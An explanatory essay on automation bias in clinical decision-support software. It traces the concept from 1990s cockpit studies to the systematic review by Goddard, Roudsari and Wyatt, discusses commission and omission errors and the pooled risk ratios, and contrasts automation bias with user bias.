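# Automation bias in clinical decision support: the concept, the work of Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, and the difference from user bias

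## Decision-support systems and the two kinds of bias in their users

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, more than the machine's reliability warrants. In medicine, the machine is often a clinical decision-support system (CDSS), software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician advice, an alert or an assessment. If the clinician adopts a wrong output, the software's error becomes the clinician's and may harm the patient.

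Psychologists who studied pilots coined the term "automation bias" in the 1990s. Kate Goddard, then a doctoral student in health informatics at City University London, and her supervisors Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt applied the concept systematically to CDSS. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. Goddard had found no earlier systematic review of the phenomenon in any field. Her thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), adds an experiment with general practitioners.

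Other authors later contrasted automation bias with user bias, the error that people bring to a system from their own prejudices, expectations or preferences. They did so in lists of the biases that affect AI. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt did not draw this contrast, and the glossary of Goddard's thesis defines automation bias, commission error and omission error, but not user bias.

### What the systems do

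The term "decision support" is loosely defined. Karsh (2009), in *Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, a white paper for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counted even paper order sets and printed guidelines, since they help a clinician decide. Research on automation bias deals with a narrower class of decision support, software that takes in facts about one patient and produces output about that patient.

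Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, classify these systems by where their knowledge comes from. In a knowledge-based system, people write if-then rules, and the program checks the patient's record against them. Other systems have no written rules for the decision. A machine-learning program, for example, finds statistical patterns in past cases and applies them to the new one.

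A drug-interaction alert is a simple example of a written rule. A doctor orders ibuprofen, a common anti-inflammatory, for a patient whose record lists warfarin, a blood thinner. The program finds the pair in its table of dangerous combinations and displays a warning about bleeding. The doctor then cancels the order or overrides the alert. Sutton and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 65% of inpatients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination.

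With diagnostic systems such as DXplain, one of the older ones, the doctor enters the patient's signs and symptoms and gets back a list of probable diagnoses. Sutton and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 87 family doctors in training took a test of 30 clinical cases. Those with DXplain scored 84%, compared with 74% for those without it. This is a respectable gain, though it was measured on test cases rather than on patients in a clinic.

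In breast screening, the software analyses the X-ray image itself and marks suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In one group, AI helped radiologists spot cancers and determined whether one or two of them would read each examination. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

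AI-supported screening did better than the standard method but still missed about a fifth of the cancers. Two different failures can cause such a miss. The software can leave the spot unmarked, or it can mark the spot and the radiologist can dismiss the mark.

### Why they help on average and still err

The case for decision support starts with how often clinicians make errors without it. Goddard cites a one-month study of 36,200 prescriptions in which 1.5% contained an error, a quarter of them serious. Of the serious errors, 58% arose in deciding what to prescribe and the rest in writing the order. Gaps in knowledge about medicines are among the most common contributing causes, and a program can address them by displaying the missing fact when the clinician places the order.

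Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 trials of systems built into electronic health records. They found modest average improvements in processes of care (whether clinicians did the recommended thing), with wide variation between trials. In the 30 trials that also included clinical outcomes, they found no significant improvement in those outcomes. Sarkar, in an editorial published with the meta-analysis, called current performance disappointing. The trials may have been too small to detect a change in patients' health, clinicians may have ignored good advice, or new errors may have offset part of the gain, and the pooled average cannot distinguish between these explanations.

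New errors do occur, and in systems that use written rules, the causes are ordinary. Someone has to update the rules as medical knowledge changes, and according to Sutton and colleagues, even the most advanced institutions have trouble keeping up. The patient's record may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a hospital's medication list may show what the pharmacy dispensed, which is not always what the patient takes.

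A gap in the patient's record can stop a reminder from appearing. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital system that reminded clinicians to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, because these patients are at higher risk of certain infections. The reminder depended on an entry in the patient's problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry, so the system produced no reminder for them even though the rule was sound.

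Machine-learning systems can also fail in ways that are harder to see from outside. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, list distributional shift first. This happens when the patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, and the predictions get worse without any outward sign. One program for reading eye scans worked well on images from one scanner but poorly on images from another, until its developers added a step to correct for the difference. A model for predicting acute kidney injury produced more false alarms over the years as the condition became less common. Challen and colleagues also warn about programs that return a low estimate of risk when relevant data are missing. If the program displays no measure of confidence, the clinician may not realise how unreliable the estimate is.

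### Automation bias and its errors

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition from older research on automation: people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The user takes a mental shortcut, or heuristic, and stops collecting and weighing the evidence because the machine appears to have done it already.

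That wording is a bit too narrow because it suggests someone who does not look at the relevant information. Lyell and colleagues point to human-factors studies in which some people called up all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. In automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, people monitor a system less because they assume it is working. Challen and colleagues say that users are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

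Average performance can hide automation bias. Suppose a doctor working alone chooses correctly in 80 cases out of 100, a program chooses correctly in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the doctor adopts every output of the program, 90 choices will be correct, ten more than before. The program corrects the doctor's mistakes in 18 cases but misleads the doctor in 8 that the doctor would have got right alone, and automation bias concerns those 8 cases.

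A doctor can usually check a system's output by consulting a drug reference, looking at the image again or asking the patient a question. If this doctor had no way to tell the good outputs from the bad ones, following all of them would seem to be the best policy available, and one could object that the doctor was not biased. Goddard also mentions the complaint that a system is less useful if its advice always needs checking. Neither her glossary nor the older definition specifies how much checking a given level of reliability calls for. Lyell and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many more errors people made with faulty decision support than with none, which requires no theory of the right amount of trust.

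The errors come in two forms. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease consultation, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

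Seeing contrary evidence does not always prevent this. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient-safety trade article, describes a nurse who was fetching Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, from an automated dispensing cabinet. The screen displayed diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar name. The nurse noticed that the screen and the medication record disagreed, but followed the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse. A dispensing cabinet is a borderline case of decision support, but the error is of the same kind.

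An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt or wrongly reported no problem. For example, a doctor who relies on the vaccination reminder might see none and send the patient without a spleen home unvaccinated, or a radiologist might overlook a visible tumour because the software did not mark it. Challen and colleagues report that automation bias may be strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. If so, omission errors are the more worrying of the two types of error, since a reassuring result gives the clinician little reason to look again.

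An error is one of commission if the system gave a false signal, and one of omission if it failed to give a true one. Lyell and colleagues therefore score a doctor who withholds a safe drug because of a false alarm as making a commission error, because the doctor complied with wrong advice. In ordinary English, the same doctor has omitted something, so the names can mislead.

Under-reliance is the opposite error, in which the clinician ignores correct automated advice. Goddard also calls it disuse, or an error of dismissal, and notes that its literature is much larger than that on over-reliance. Karsh cites high raw rates of ignored alerts. Clinicians overrode more than 90% of drug-safety alerts in some studies, and in another, primary care physicians who could customise their alerts still ignored 88%.

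Most of those overrides were probably not errors. Sutton and colleagues cite findings that up to 95% of alerts are inconsequential, and a doctor who dismisses an irrelevant warning is doing the job properly. But dismissing so many warnings creates a habit, known as alert fatigue, of dismissing the important ones too.

Measuring under-reliance requires knowing that the advice was right. Lyell and colleagues ensured this in a simulation with 120 medical students, where every correct alert concerned a drug that was plainly unsafe for the patient. The students overrode the alert and prescribed the drug in 8.3% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues classify these cases as omission errors because a dangerous prescription went through, but under-reliance describes them better because the software had alerted the students.

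### User bias, and a case with two doctors

User bias is error that comes from the prejudices, expectations or preferences people bring to a system. These exist before the software produces any output, and they affect what people enter, which outputs they believe and how they interpret the others.

An invented case illustrates the two biases. A man with sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, arrives at an emergency department during an attack. He has had morphine many times without trouble, and it is the right drug for him now.

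Dr Hall orders morphine for a patient. Because of a faulty rule, the hospital's prescribing software displays a warning against morphine and proposes paracetamol alone. A drug reference is one click away and the patient's history is on the same screen, but Dr Hall checks neither. She assumes that the program has picked up something she missed, and changes the order. The patient spends the night in pain. This is a commission error caused by automation bias, because she had made the correct decision on her own and changed it after seeing the software's output.

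A month later the hospital has corrected the rule. The same man comes back in the same state, and Dr Marsh is on duty. The software recommends morphine at a suitable dose. Dr Marsh believes that patients like this one exaggerate their pain to obtain opioids. He assumes the recommendation is meant for patients in "real" pain, decides it does not apply to this man, and orders paracetamol.

The patient gets the same wrong drug both times, but the errors have different causes. Dr Hall's error came from a faulty rule in the system, and with the corrected rule she would have kept to morphine. Dr Marsh had the corrected rule in front of him but still chose the wrong drug because of a stereotype he held before he opened the record.

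The two biases are easy to confuse, partly because both belong to people. The software did not make Dr Hall skip the drug reference. She and Dr Marsh differ in the source of the false belief each acted on. A count of prescriptions would not be enough to identify Dr Marsh's bias, because an audit would show only that he overrode a correct recommendation, as a colleague tired of alerts might also have done.

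## From cockpit automation to clinical software, 1990s to 2010

Computers in 1990s airliners calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated, diagnosed faults and flew the aircraft. The aviation industry had added much of this automation to reduce human error, which contributed to many accidents. Psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center found that the automation also led pilots to make new kinds of mistakes.

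### The engine-fire study

An early experiment, reported in *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), tested two electronic checklists in a NASA flight simulator, with a paper checklist as the control. One electronic version required the crew to confirm each item by hand, while the other detected completed items and marked them off itself. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs.

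Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two electronic checklists with a paper one in a simulated emergency in which the crew had to shut down an engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical study of the concept, the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

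The 25% figure matters as much as the 75%, because it shows that some pilots shut down the wrong engine without any automated advice. The rate was 50 percentage points higher with automated advice, but that difference probably comes from very few crews. If these were the flights that Degani and Palmer describe, and the twelve crews were spread evenly over the three checklists, then 75% is three crews out of four and 25% is one.

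Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information whenever a procedure becomes more automatic, even when pilots carry it out from memory rather than with a computer. They worried specifically that crews using electronic checklists would rely on the aircraft's state as the checklist displayed it and not look at the aircraft's instruments.

### Who coined the term

Goddard credits the term "automation bias" to a 1999 paper by Skitka and colleagues, while other authors cite Mosier and Skitka (1996). The credit belongs to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka together, and the term was in use by 1996 at the latest. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) uses and defines it. In a 1998 study of pilots in highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues called automation bias "recently documented". Skitka's account of the research programme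 cites the group's work on the subject back to 1994.

The definition that Lyell and colleagues use comes from this group. Automation bias originally meant the omission and commission errors that result when automated cues replace vigilance. Later authors used the name for the tendency that produces those errors. A pilot who never checks an unreliable aid, but happens to fly only on days when it works, makes no such errors and so shows automation bias only in the later sense.

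Mosier and colleagues reported two studies in 1996, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the comparison relies on participants' own reports of how accountable they felt. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would not necessarily help. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

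### The experiment with students

None of this showed that an automated aid makes people less vigilant, because someone who misses an event that the aid failed to announce might also have missed it without the aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for this effect by giving an aid to some people and not to others. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

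Eighty undergraduates worked on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

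The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, did not report six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Students could make an omission error when the aid reported nothing and a commission error when its instruction was wrong. Skitka counted an omission error only if the student did not respond at all, so noticing the event but pressing the wrong button did not count.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The information that contradicted the aid was on the same screen each time.

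Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table below breaks down the scores. Skitka does not report how students without the aid did on the six events in the third row, so that figure is their total score minus their scores on the other two groups of events.

| Events | Mean correct responses with the aid | Mean correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
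| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about eleven correct responses and took away about six, so over all 100 events participants with automation did better than those without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the twelve events on which the aid failed. The experiment therefore does not show that people do better without automation overall.

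A student who only followed the aid would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided students scored and more than the average student scored alone. One could therefore argue that the aided students behaved sensibly, like the doctor who adopts every output of a good program, but the argument is weaker here because the students knew that the gauges were always right and could see them. Students with attention to spare, at least, would have scored higher by using the aid as a reminder and checking the gauge before pressing the button than by only following the aid or working without it.

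The students relied heavily on the aid even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. It announced 94% of events, but the students put this figure at 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much.

Students' errors did vary with their beliefs about the aid. Those who thought that it made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it had failed on a larger share of events made fewer errors. Skitka describes this last group as the students who considered the aid most reliable, and calls the picture contradictory. But if a higher share reflects more doubt about the aid, the results are consistent.

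In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would catch the errors. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs made no fewer errors than the individuals. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Only students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand did better, following 2.59 of six wrong instructions compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs is discouraging for hospitals, where a second reader or a pharmacist is a common safeguard, although students who had just met and had multiplication problems to solve are a poor substitute for a clinical team.

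### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Pilots and students could also err by ignoring automation that was right. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named both errors and a third problem that is not the user's fault.

Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, so it includes both automation complacency and automation bias. The word is unfortunate because misusing a machine ordinarily means doing something forbidden with it, while a pilot who relies too much on an autopilot may be using it as the airline intended.

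Parasuraman and Riley call under-reliance "disuse" and trace it mainly to false alarms, which often occur because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, and a program flags 99% of the dangerous ones but also 1% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 prescriptions, it gives 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Fewer than one warning in ten is correct, even though the program classifies 99% of prescriptions correctly. The designers could reduce false warnings by making the program less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the dangerous prescriptions.

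"Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering how people will perform as a result. The operator gets the remaining tasks, and the main one is often watching the machine. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, cuts the time for each patient and expects the doctor to catch the software's errors would fit their description.

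Reliance also depends on trust, workload and perceived risk. Because these factors interact and people differ so much, Parasuraman and Riley thought it difficult to predict whether a given person would use a given system. This is a reason for caution about any single rate of automation bias, including the pooled rates that Goddard and her supervisors later calculated.

### Complacency and attention

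Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Studies of complacency measured how well people monitored an automated process, while studies of automation bias looked at the decisions people made with an aid. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures and proposed that the two phenomena overlap because both depend on attention.

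Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both beginners and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. The student experiment shows how the same process can lead to automation bias. The joystick needed constant attention and the aid usually announced events, so students seemed to have little reason to keep scanning the gauges. Students who weren't looking at the gauges missed events that the aid failed to announce, which were omission errors, and pressed the button when it announced false ones, which were commission errors. A student might also have glanced at the correct gauge without taking in what it displayed.

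On this account, complacency appears in how a person monitors, and automation bias appears in what the person then does or fails to do. The two are hardest to separate in omission errors, where poor monitoring and the missed action are nearly the same event. Commission errors are easier to attribute to automation bias, since the person has acted on wrong advice.

In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it, and they did not find the work any easier. This result fits this account poorly, because students who had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick should have tracked the target better. The aid may still have reduced how often they scanned the gauges, but any attention it saved brought no measurable benefit elsewhere.

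Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two explanations for automation bias: people take a mental shortcut to save effort, or they overtrust the machine, believing it is more capable than it is. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to overtrust. Evidence from Skitka's group supports each explanation under different conditions. When contradictory information was easy to see, belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people complied with wrong advice. When people had to look for the information, this belief mattered less and vigilance mattered more. Which explanation applies may therefore depend on how much effort checking takes.

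Jovchevski and colleagues use this to distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the machine without consulting the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The nurse at the dispensing cabinet is an example of the strong form. The weak form closely resembles complacency. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because making the evidence easier to find would do little for someone who has already seen it.

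Their limits on the concept are less convincing for medicine. They hold that an error caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, because the person had no fair chance to check. That is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but a doctor who accepts a wrong alert at the end of an overloaded shift has still relied on the machine instead of checking. Parasuraman and Manzey list workload and time pressure among the factors that affect the strength of automation bias, so it would be odd to exclude an error from the definition because either was extreme.

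Parasuraman and Manzey found more automation bias when an aid recommended a specific action than when it only helped the user analyse the situation. They also found more bias when the aid didn't indicate how confident users should be in each output. Both findings apply to much clinical software, which often proposes a drug or names a diagnosis.

### The idea enters medicine

Clinical researchers measured the same effect in diagnostic software. In 1999, the year the student experiment appeared, Friedman, Elstein and colleagues published *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, a multisite study of two such systems. They compared the diagnoses doctors listed before and after consulting the software. The consultation led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their lists in 12% of cases and to drop it in 6%.

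There was one harmful consultation for every two helpful ones, which left a net gain of six percentage points. Friedman and colleagues could see the harm because they recorded each doctor's initial answer. Changing an answer after seeing a system's advice is called decision switching, and Goddard later counted such switches in her prescribing experiment.

The 6% is an imperfect measure of automation bias, however. Skitka's students had gauges that were certain to be right, so they had no good reason to ignore them. A doctor with a difficult case has nothing comparable. The correct diagnosis may have been fourth on the list and little more than a guess, and a doctor who dropped it after reading a plausible alternative may still have thought it through. Distinguishing such a revision from blind acceptance would require a record of the doctor's reasoning or of what the doctor checked.

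Computer-read electrocardiograms and computer-aided mammography come closer to the conditions of the cockpit experiments. In both, the clinician can check the software against the tracing or image at hand, without opening another record or examining the patient again. Clinicians can still accept wrong advice, as they did with the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation.

Research on these two technologies raised a problem for the theory from aviation. Pilots have many tasks at once, and most explanations of automation bias assumed divided attention, but a radiologist examining a mammogram may have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later review that found automation bias in cancer detection, computer-read electrocardiograms and clinical decision support even when no second task competed for attention. Divided attention can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but automation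 bias can occur without it. When there is only one task, it becomes more plausible that readers find the image hard to interpret or trust the software more than their own judgment.

By then, specialists in health informatics had begun to use the aviation term. Coiera, Westbrook and Wyatt (2006), in *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems*, list automation bias among their keywords, next to electronic prescribing. They cite the 1999 student experiment and the later work on whether crews do better than individuals. They also cite Friedman's study of diagnostic software, trials of CDSS, and research on how often doctors override drug alerts.

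The 2006 survey also connects Jeremy Wyatt to the subject, six years before Goddard completed her thesis under his supervision. He was then at the University of Dundee and had written a textbook on evaluation methods in biomedical informatics with Charles Friedman. He therefore already knew both lines of research when Goddard took up the topic. Two adjacent keywords in the survey became the subject of her doctorate.

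## The systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011–2012

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt set out to collect results like Friedman's from every field in which people work with automated advice.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the review in stages. *Decision support and automation bias* (2011) presents the method and preliminary results, and concludes that automation bias is significant but poorly defined. In a conference paper that year, Goddard and colleagues called it a "hidden issue" in the use of CDSS, which is a fair description because most trials reported only average results. The full review appeared online in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in June 2011 and in print in 2012, so later authors cite it under either year. Chapter 3 of Goddard's thesis covers the review at greater length and gives the counts behind its percentages.

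### Search and selection

Between September 2009 and January 2010, Goddard searched five databases: PubMed, CINAHL (nursing), PsycInfo (psychology), IEEE (engineering) and Web of Science. She set no date limit but included only papers in English.

Few authors used the term "automation bias", so Goddard ran two searches in each database. The first was for papers that combined three themes: automation or decision support, human behaviour, and task performance or error. The second combined the first theme with "automation bias" and terms authors used instead, such as "complacency", "over reliance" and "confirmation bias". The first search returned 12,322 of the 13,821 records, and the second returned only 1,499.

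The review included papers that had empirical data on people using automated decision support and some indication of how they used it, such as how often they agreed with the advice, how their answers changed after seeing it, or what kinds of error they made. Participants could be novices or experts, in a laboratory or at work. Goddard excluded papers that measured only the software's accuracy or only the effect on patients, because neither measure can show whether a user relied on the advice too much. She also excluded studies of group decisions, which is a loss for medicine because clinicians often decide in teams.

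Screening titles and abstracts reduced the records to 467. Goddard identified 119 papers for full review, and the final set contained 74. Nine of the 74 came from following up citations and one from personal correspondence. The last was Wyatt's own account of a field trial of ACORN, an expert system for patients with chest pain. Since about one paper in seven came from outside the database searches, the searches probably missed others.

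Goddard scored the papers on whether their design supported their conclusions, whether the results would apply elsewhere, and how relevant they were. She dropped three papers as irrelevant but set no minimum score, because methodologists had warned that strict thresholds can skew a review. The scores therefore mattered mostly later, when she chose which studies to pool.

To test the selection, a second rater screened 100 abstracts from which the first had picked 13. The second picked 17, including all 13. The thesis reports 87% agreement, but these figures give 96%, which fits the reported kappa of 0.84 (a measure of agreement beyond chance). The two raters clearly understood the criteria the same way. The exercise did not test whether they would extract the same numbers from the full papers, which is harder.

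Of the 74 studies, 31 came from healthcare, and 14 of those dealt with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Another 27 came from aviation, six from general research on human–computer interaction, three from the military and seven from other fields. The thesis prints slightly lower totals for aviation and for the rest of healthcare, but the rows of its table add up to the figures given here. Goddard combined the fields on the grounds that the same psychological tendency probably operates in all of them. That is plausible, but it does not make the rates comparable, because a cockpit alarm interrupts the pilot, while much clinical advice stays on the screen until someone reads it.

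### Correct decisions overturned

Goddard considers the "negative consultation" the clearest measure of automation bias. In such a consultation, the user starts with the right answer, sees the system's output, and changes to a wrong one. Four studies reported how often this happened. Friedman found it in 6% of cases, Westbrook (2005) in 7%, Berner (2003) in 8% (21 of 272), and McKibbon (2006) in 11%.

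These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the user was wrong from the start and so had no correct answer to lose. Participants in Westbrook's study worked through 557 cases and had the right answer in 29% of them before using the system and in 50% afterwards. A loss of 7% of all cases is therefore about a quarter of the answers that were right to begin with. The same figures imply that 28% of cases went from wrong to right, so users corrected four answers for each right answer they lost. That ratio would help a hospital decide whether to buy the system, while a designer trying to make it safer would want to know what share of initially right answers users lost.

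The 11% is the weakest figure in the range because McKibbon's physicians answered simulated clinical questions using electronic information resources they had selected themselves. This is closer to looking something up than to receiving a program's advice about a patient. Without this study, the range would be 6% to 8%.

The rate also depends on how often the advice was wrong, which very few of the healthcare studies reported. If a system gave wrong advice in 10% of cases and misled users in 6% of all cases, then users followed most of the wrong advice. If it gave wrong advice in half of all cases, the same 6% would suggest that users were fairly good at spotting it.

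These studies also had no control group that reconsidered each case without the system. People sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice, so not every switch can be attributed to the software. Goddard declined to pool the four results because the switches were incidental findings, reported without controlling for other causes.

### The risk ratio

Four other healthcare studies did have a control group. In Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009), people read electrocardiograms (ECGs), some with a mistaken computer interpretation beside the tracing and others with the tracing alone. Sowan (2006) asked nurses to detect errors in children's drug infusions by checking them against either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

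| Study | Wrong decisions with computer output | Wrong decisions without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (pooled) |

A risk ratio is the risk of an error in one group divided by the risk in the other. In Hillson's study, 87% divided by 70% gives 1.24. A ratio of 1 would mean that the computer's output made no difference. The pooled ratio gives more weight to the more precise studies, so it differs slightly from the result of dividing the figures in the bottom row.

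The 95% confidence interval for the pooled ratio runs from 1.11 to 1.44, which means roughly that the data are compatible with true ratios in that range. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Tsai's and Sowan's studies each had an interval that included 1, so neither would have been enough on its own to establish a difference.

The statement that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% comes from the ratio of 1.26, and it describes a relative increase. In 100 cases where the computer is wrong, people without its advice would make about 42 errors and people with it about 53. At this rate, a system that was wrong in one case out of ten would add about one error per 100 cases. It would be worth having if it prevented two equally serious errors in the other 90.

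The control groups also show how easily one can overstate automation bias. In Tsai's study, 78 of the 180 readings made without the computer contained the error that the computer would have suggested. Someone looking only at the assisted readings might have blamed the software for all 93 errors in them, when it probably accounted for about 15.

Some of those errors could have had serious consequences. In Southern's study, 17 of the 56 residents who saw the mistaken interpretation recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who saw the tracing alone.

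The 26% figure is still less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The three ECG studies carry 87% of the weight, so it is mostly a finding about ECGs. Sowan's study differs from them because the nurses were comparing an infusion with an order and had no advice to accept or reject, but leaving it out would barely change the ratio.

A more serious problem is that the analysis treats every reading as an independent observation. The 360 readings from Tsai's study came from only thirty physicians, and a physician who is misled once is likely to be misled again. Allowing for this would have widened the confidence interval.

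It is also unclear how the four studies were chosen for pooling. Goddard writes that she chose papers with high quality scores and similar methods, but she introduces them as four papers in which wrong output reduced people's accuracy. If studies had to find harm to be included, the pooled ratio is too high. The usual check for missing negative results is a funnel plot, which compares the results of small and large studies, but it can reveal very little with only four studies. Goddard described the analysis as small and indicative.

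### A common effect of uncertain size

Studies of computer-aided detection gave mixed results. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that readers find) should fall if readers pass over whatever the software leaves unmarked, and specificity should fall if they accept its false marks. Four studies found that both fell when the software was inaccurate. In four others, sensitivity rose while specificity fell, and three reported no automation bias.

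Moberg (2001), one of the three, suggested that this was because the software's false marks were mostly in different places from those that human readers found suspicious, so the readers could easily dismiss them. The ECG studies seem to show the opposite, since many people made the same mistake as the computer even without its help. Perhaps a wrong output does the most damage when the user was already inclined to make the same mistake.

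The aviation studies differed on which kind of error was more common. Skitka's group found more commission errors than omission errors in two studies. Mosier (1997) found omission errors in 55% of opportunities and no commission errors. Dixon (2006) helps explain how this can happen by separating "reliance", what people do while the system signals that all is well, from "compliance", what they do when it calls for action. Someone may stop looking at the instruments while the system is silent but check them carefully after every alarm.

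Goddard and colleagues concluded that automation bias appears to be a "fairly robust and generic effect" across fields. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a work of legal scholarship, quotes this phrase in discussing automated decisions by public bodies. The phrase is reasonable if it means that researchers have found the effect in many settings, but it does not indicate the size of the effect in any of them. Goddard is more guarded in the thesis, writing that authors often postulate automation bias but that clear empirical evidence for it is lacking.

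The review cannot establish how common automation bias is among users of CDSS in general, mainly because few of its 74 studies set out to measure it. The studies usually tested whether a system helped, and evidence of over-reliance emerged in a later analysis of the data. The title and abstract often did not mention this evidence, which makes such papers hard to find by searching. In many more trials, researchers may have recorded overturned decisions without reporting them, or looked for them and found none. The studies the review did find were often simulations, in which no patients were at risk.

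### Factors that affect reliance

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt grouped the factors that affect reliance on clinical decision support by whether they relate to the user, the task, the system or the setting. The support for these factors ranges from controlled experiments to guesswork.

Eight papers dealt with the user's experience. People who were new to a task tended to follow wrong advice more often, but they also gained the most from the system. Both results could arise because beginners defer more to the machine. If so, keeping the software from them would do them more harm than good. Experience with the system itself can have the opposite effect. Bailey (2005) found that people monitored an automated system less well as they became familiar with it. Researchers cannot assign years of practice at random, so experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways, such as age. In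 a study of medication management systems by Ho (2005), older participants made more errors.

Lee and Moray (1996) described reliance as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself. Consistent with this, Dreiseitl (2005) found that physicians diagnosing skin lesions were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. Deferring when unsure is often sensible. It leads to avoidable errors only if people are unsure when they are right or trust the system more than its accuracy warrants.

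Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt suggest that trust may be the strongest influence, partly because more studies had examined it than any other factor. This is weak evidence because the number of studies on a topic mostly reflects what interested researchers. In many of the studies, participants also rated their own trust, and people who have just followed a system's advice may say they trust it because they followed it.

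Among task factors, workload had the best evidence. In several experiments, people with more to do relied on automation more heavily or monitored it less. Xu (2007), however, found that difficult trials improved performance, perhaps because they made people examine the data more closely. For time pressure, Goddard cites only a suggestion by Sarter (2001) that it could push users towards relying on the system. The review's abstract nevertheless lists workload, task complexity and time constraint together, as if the evidence for each were equally good.

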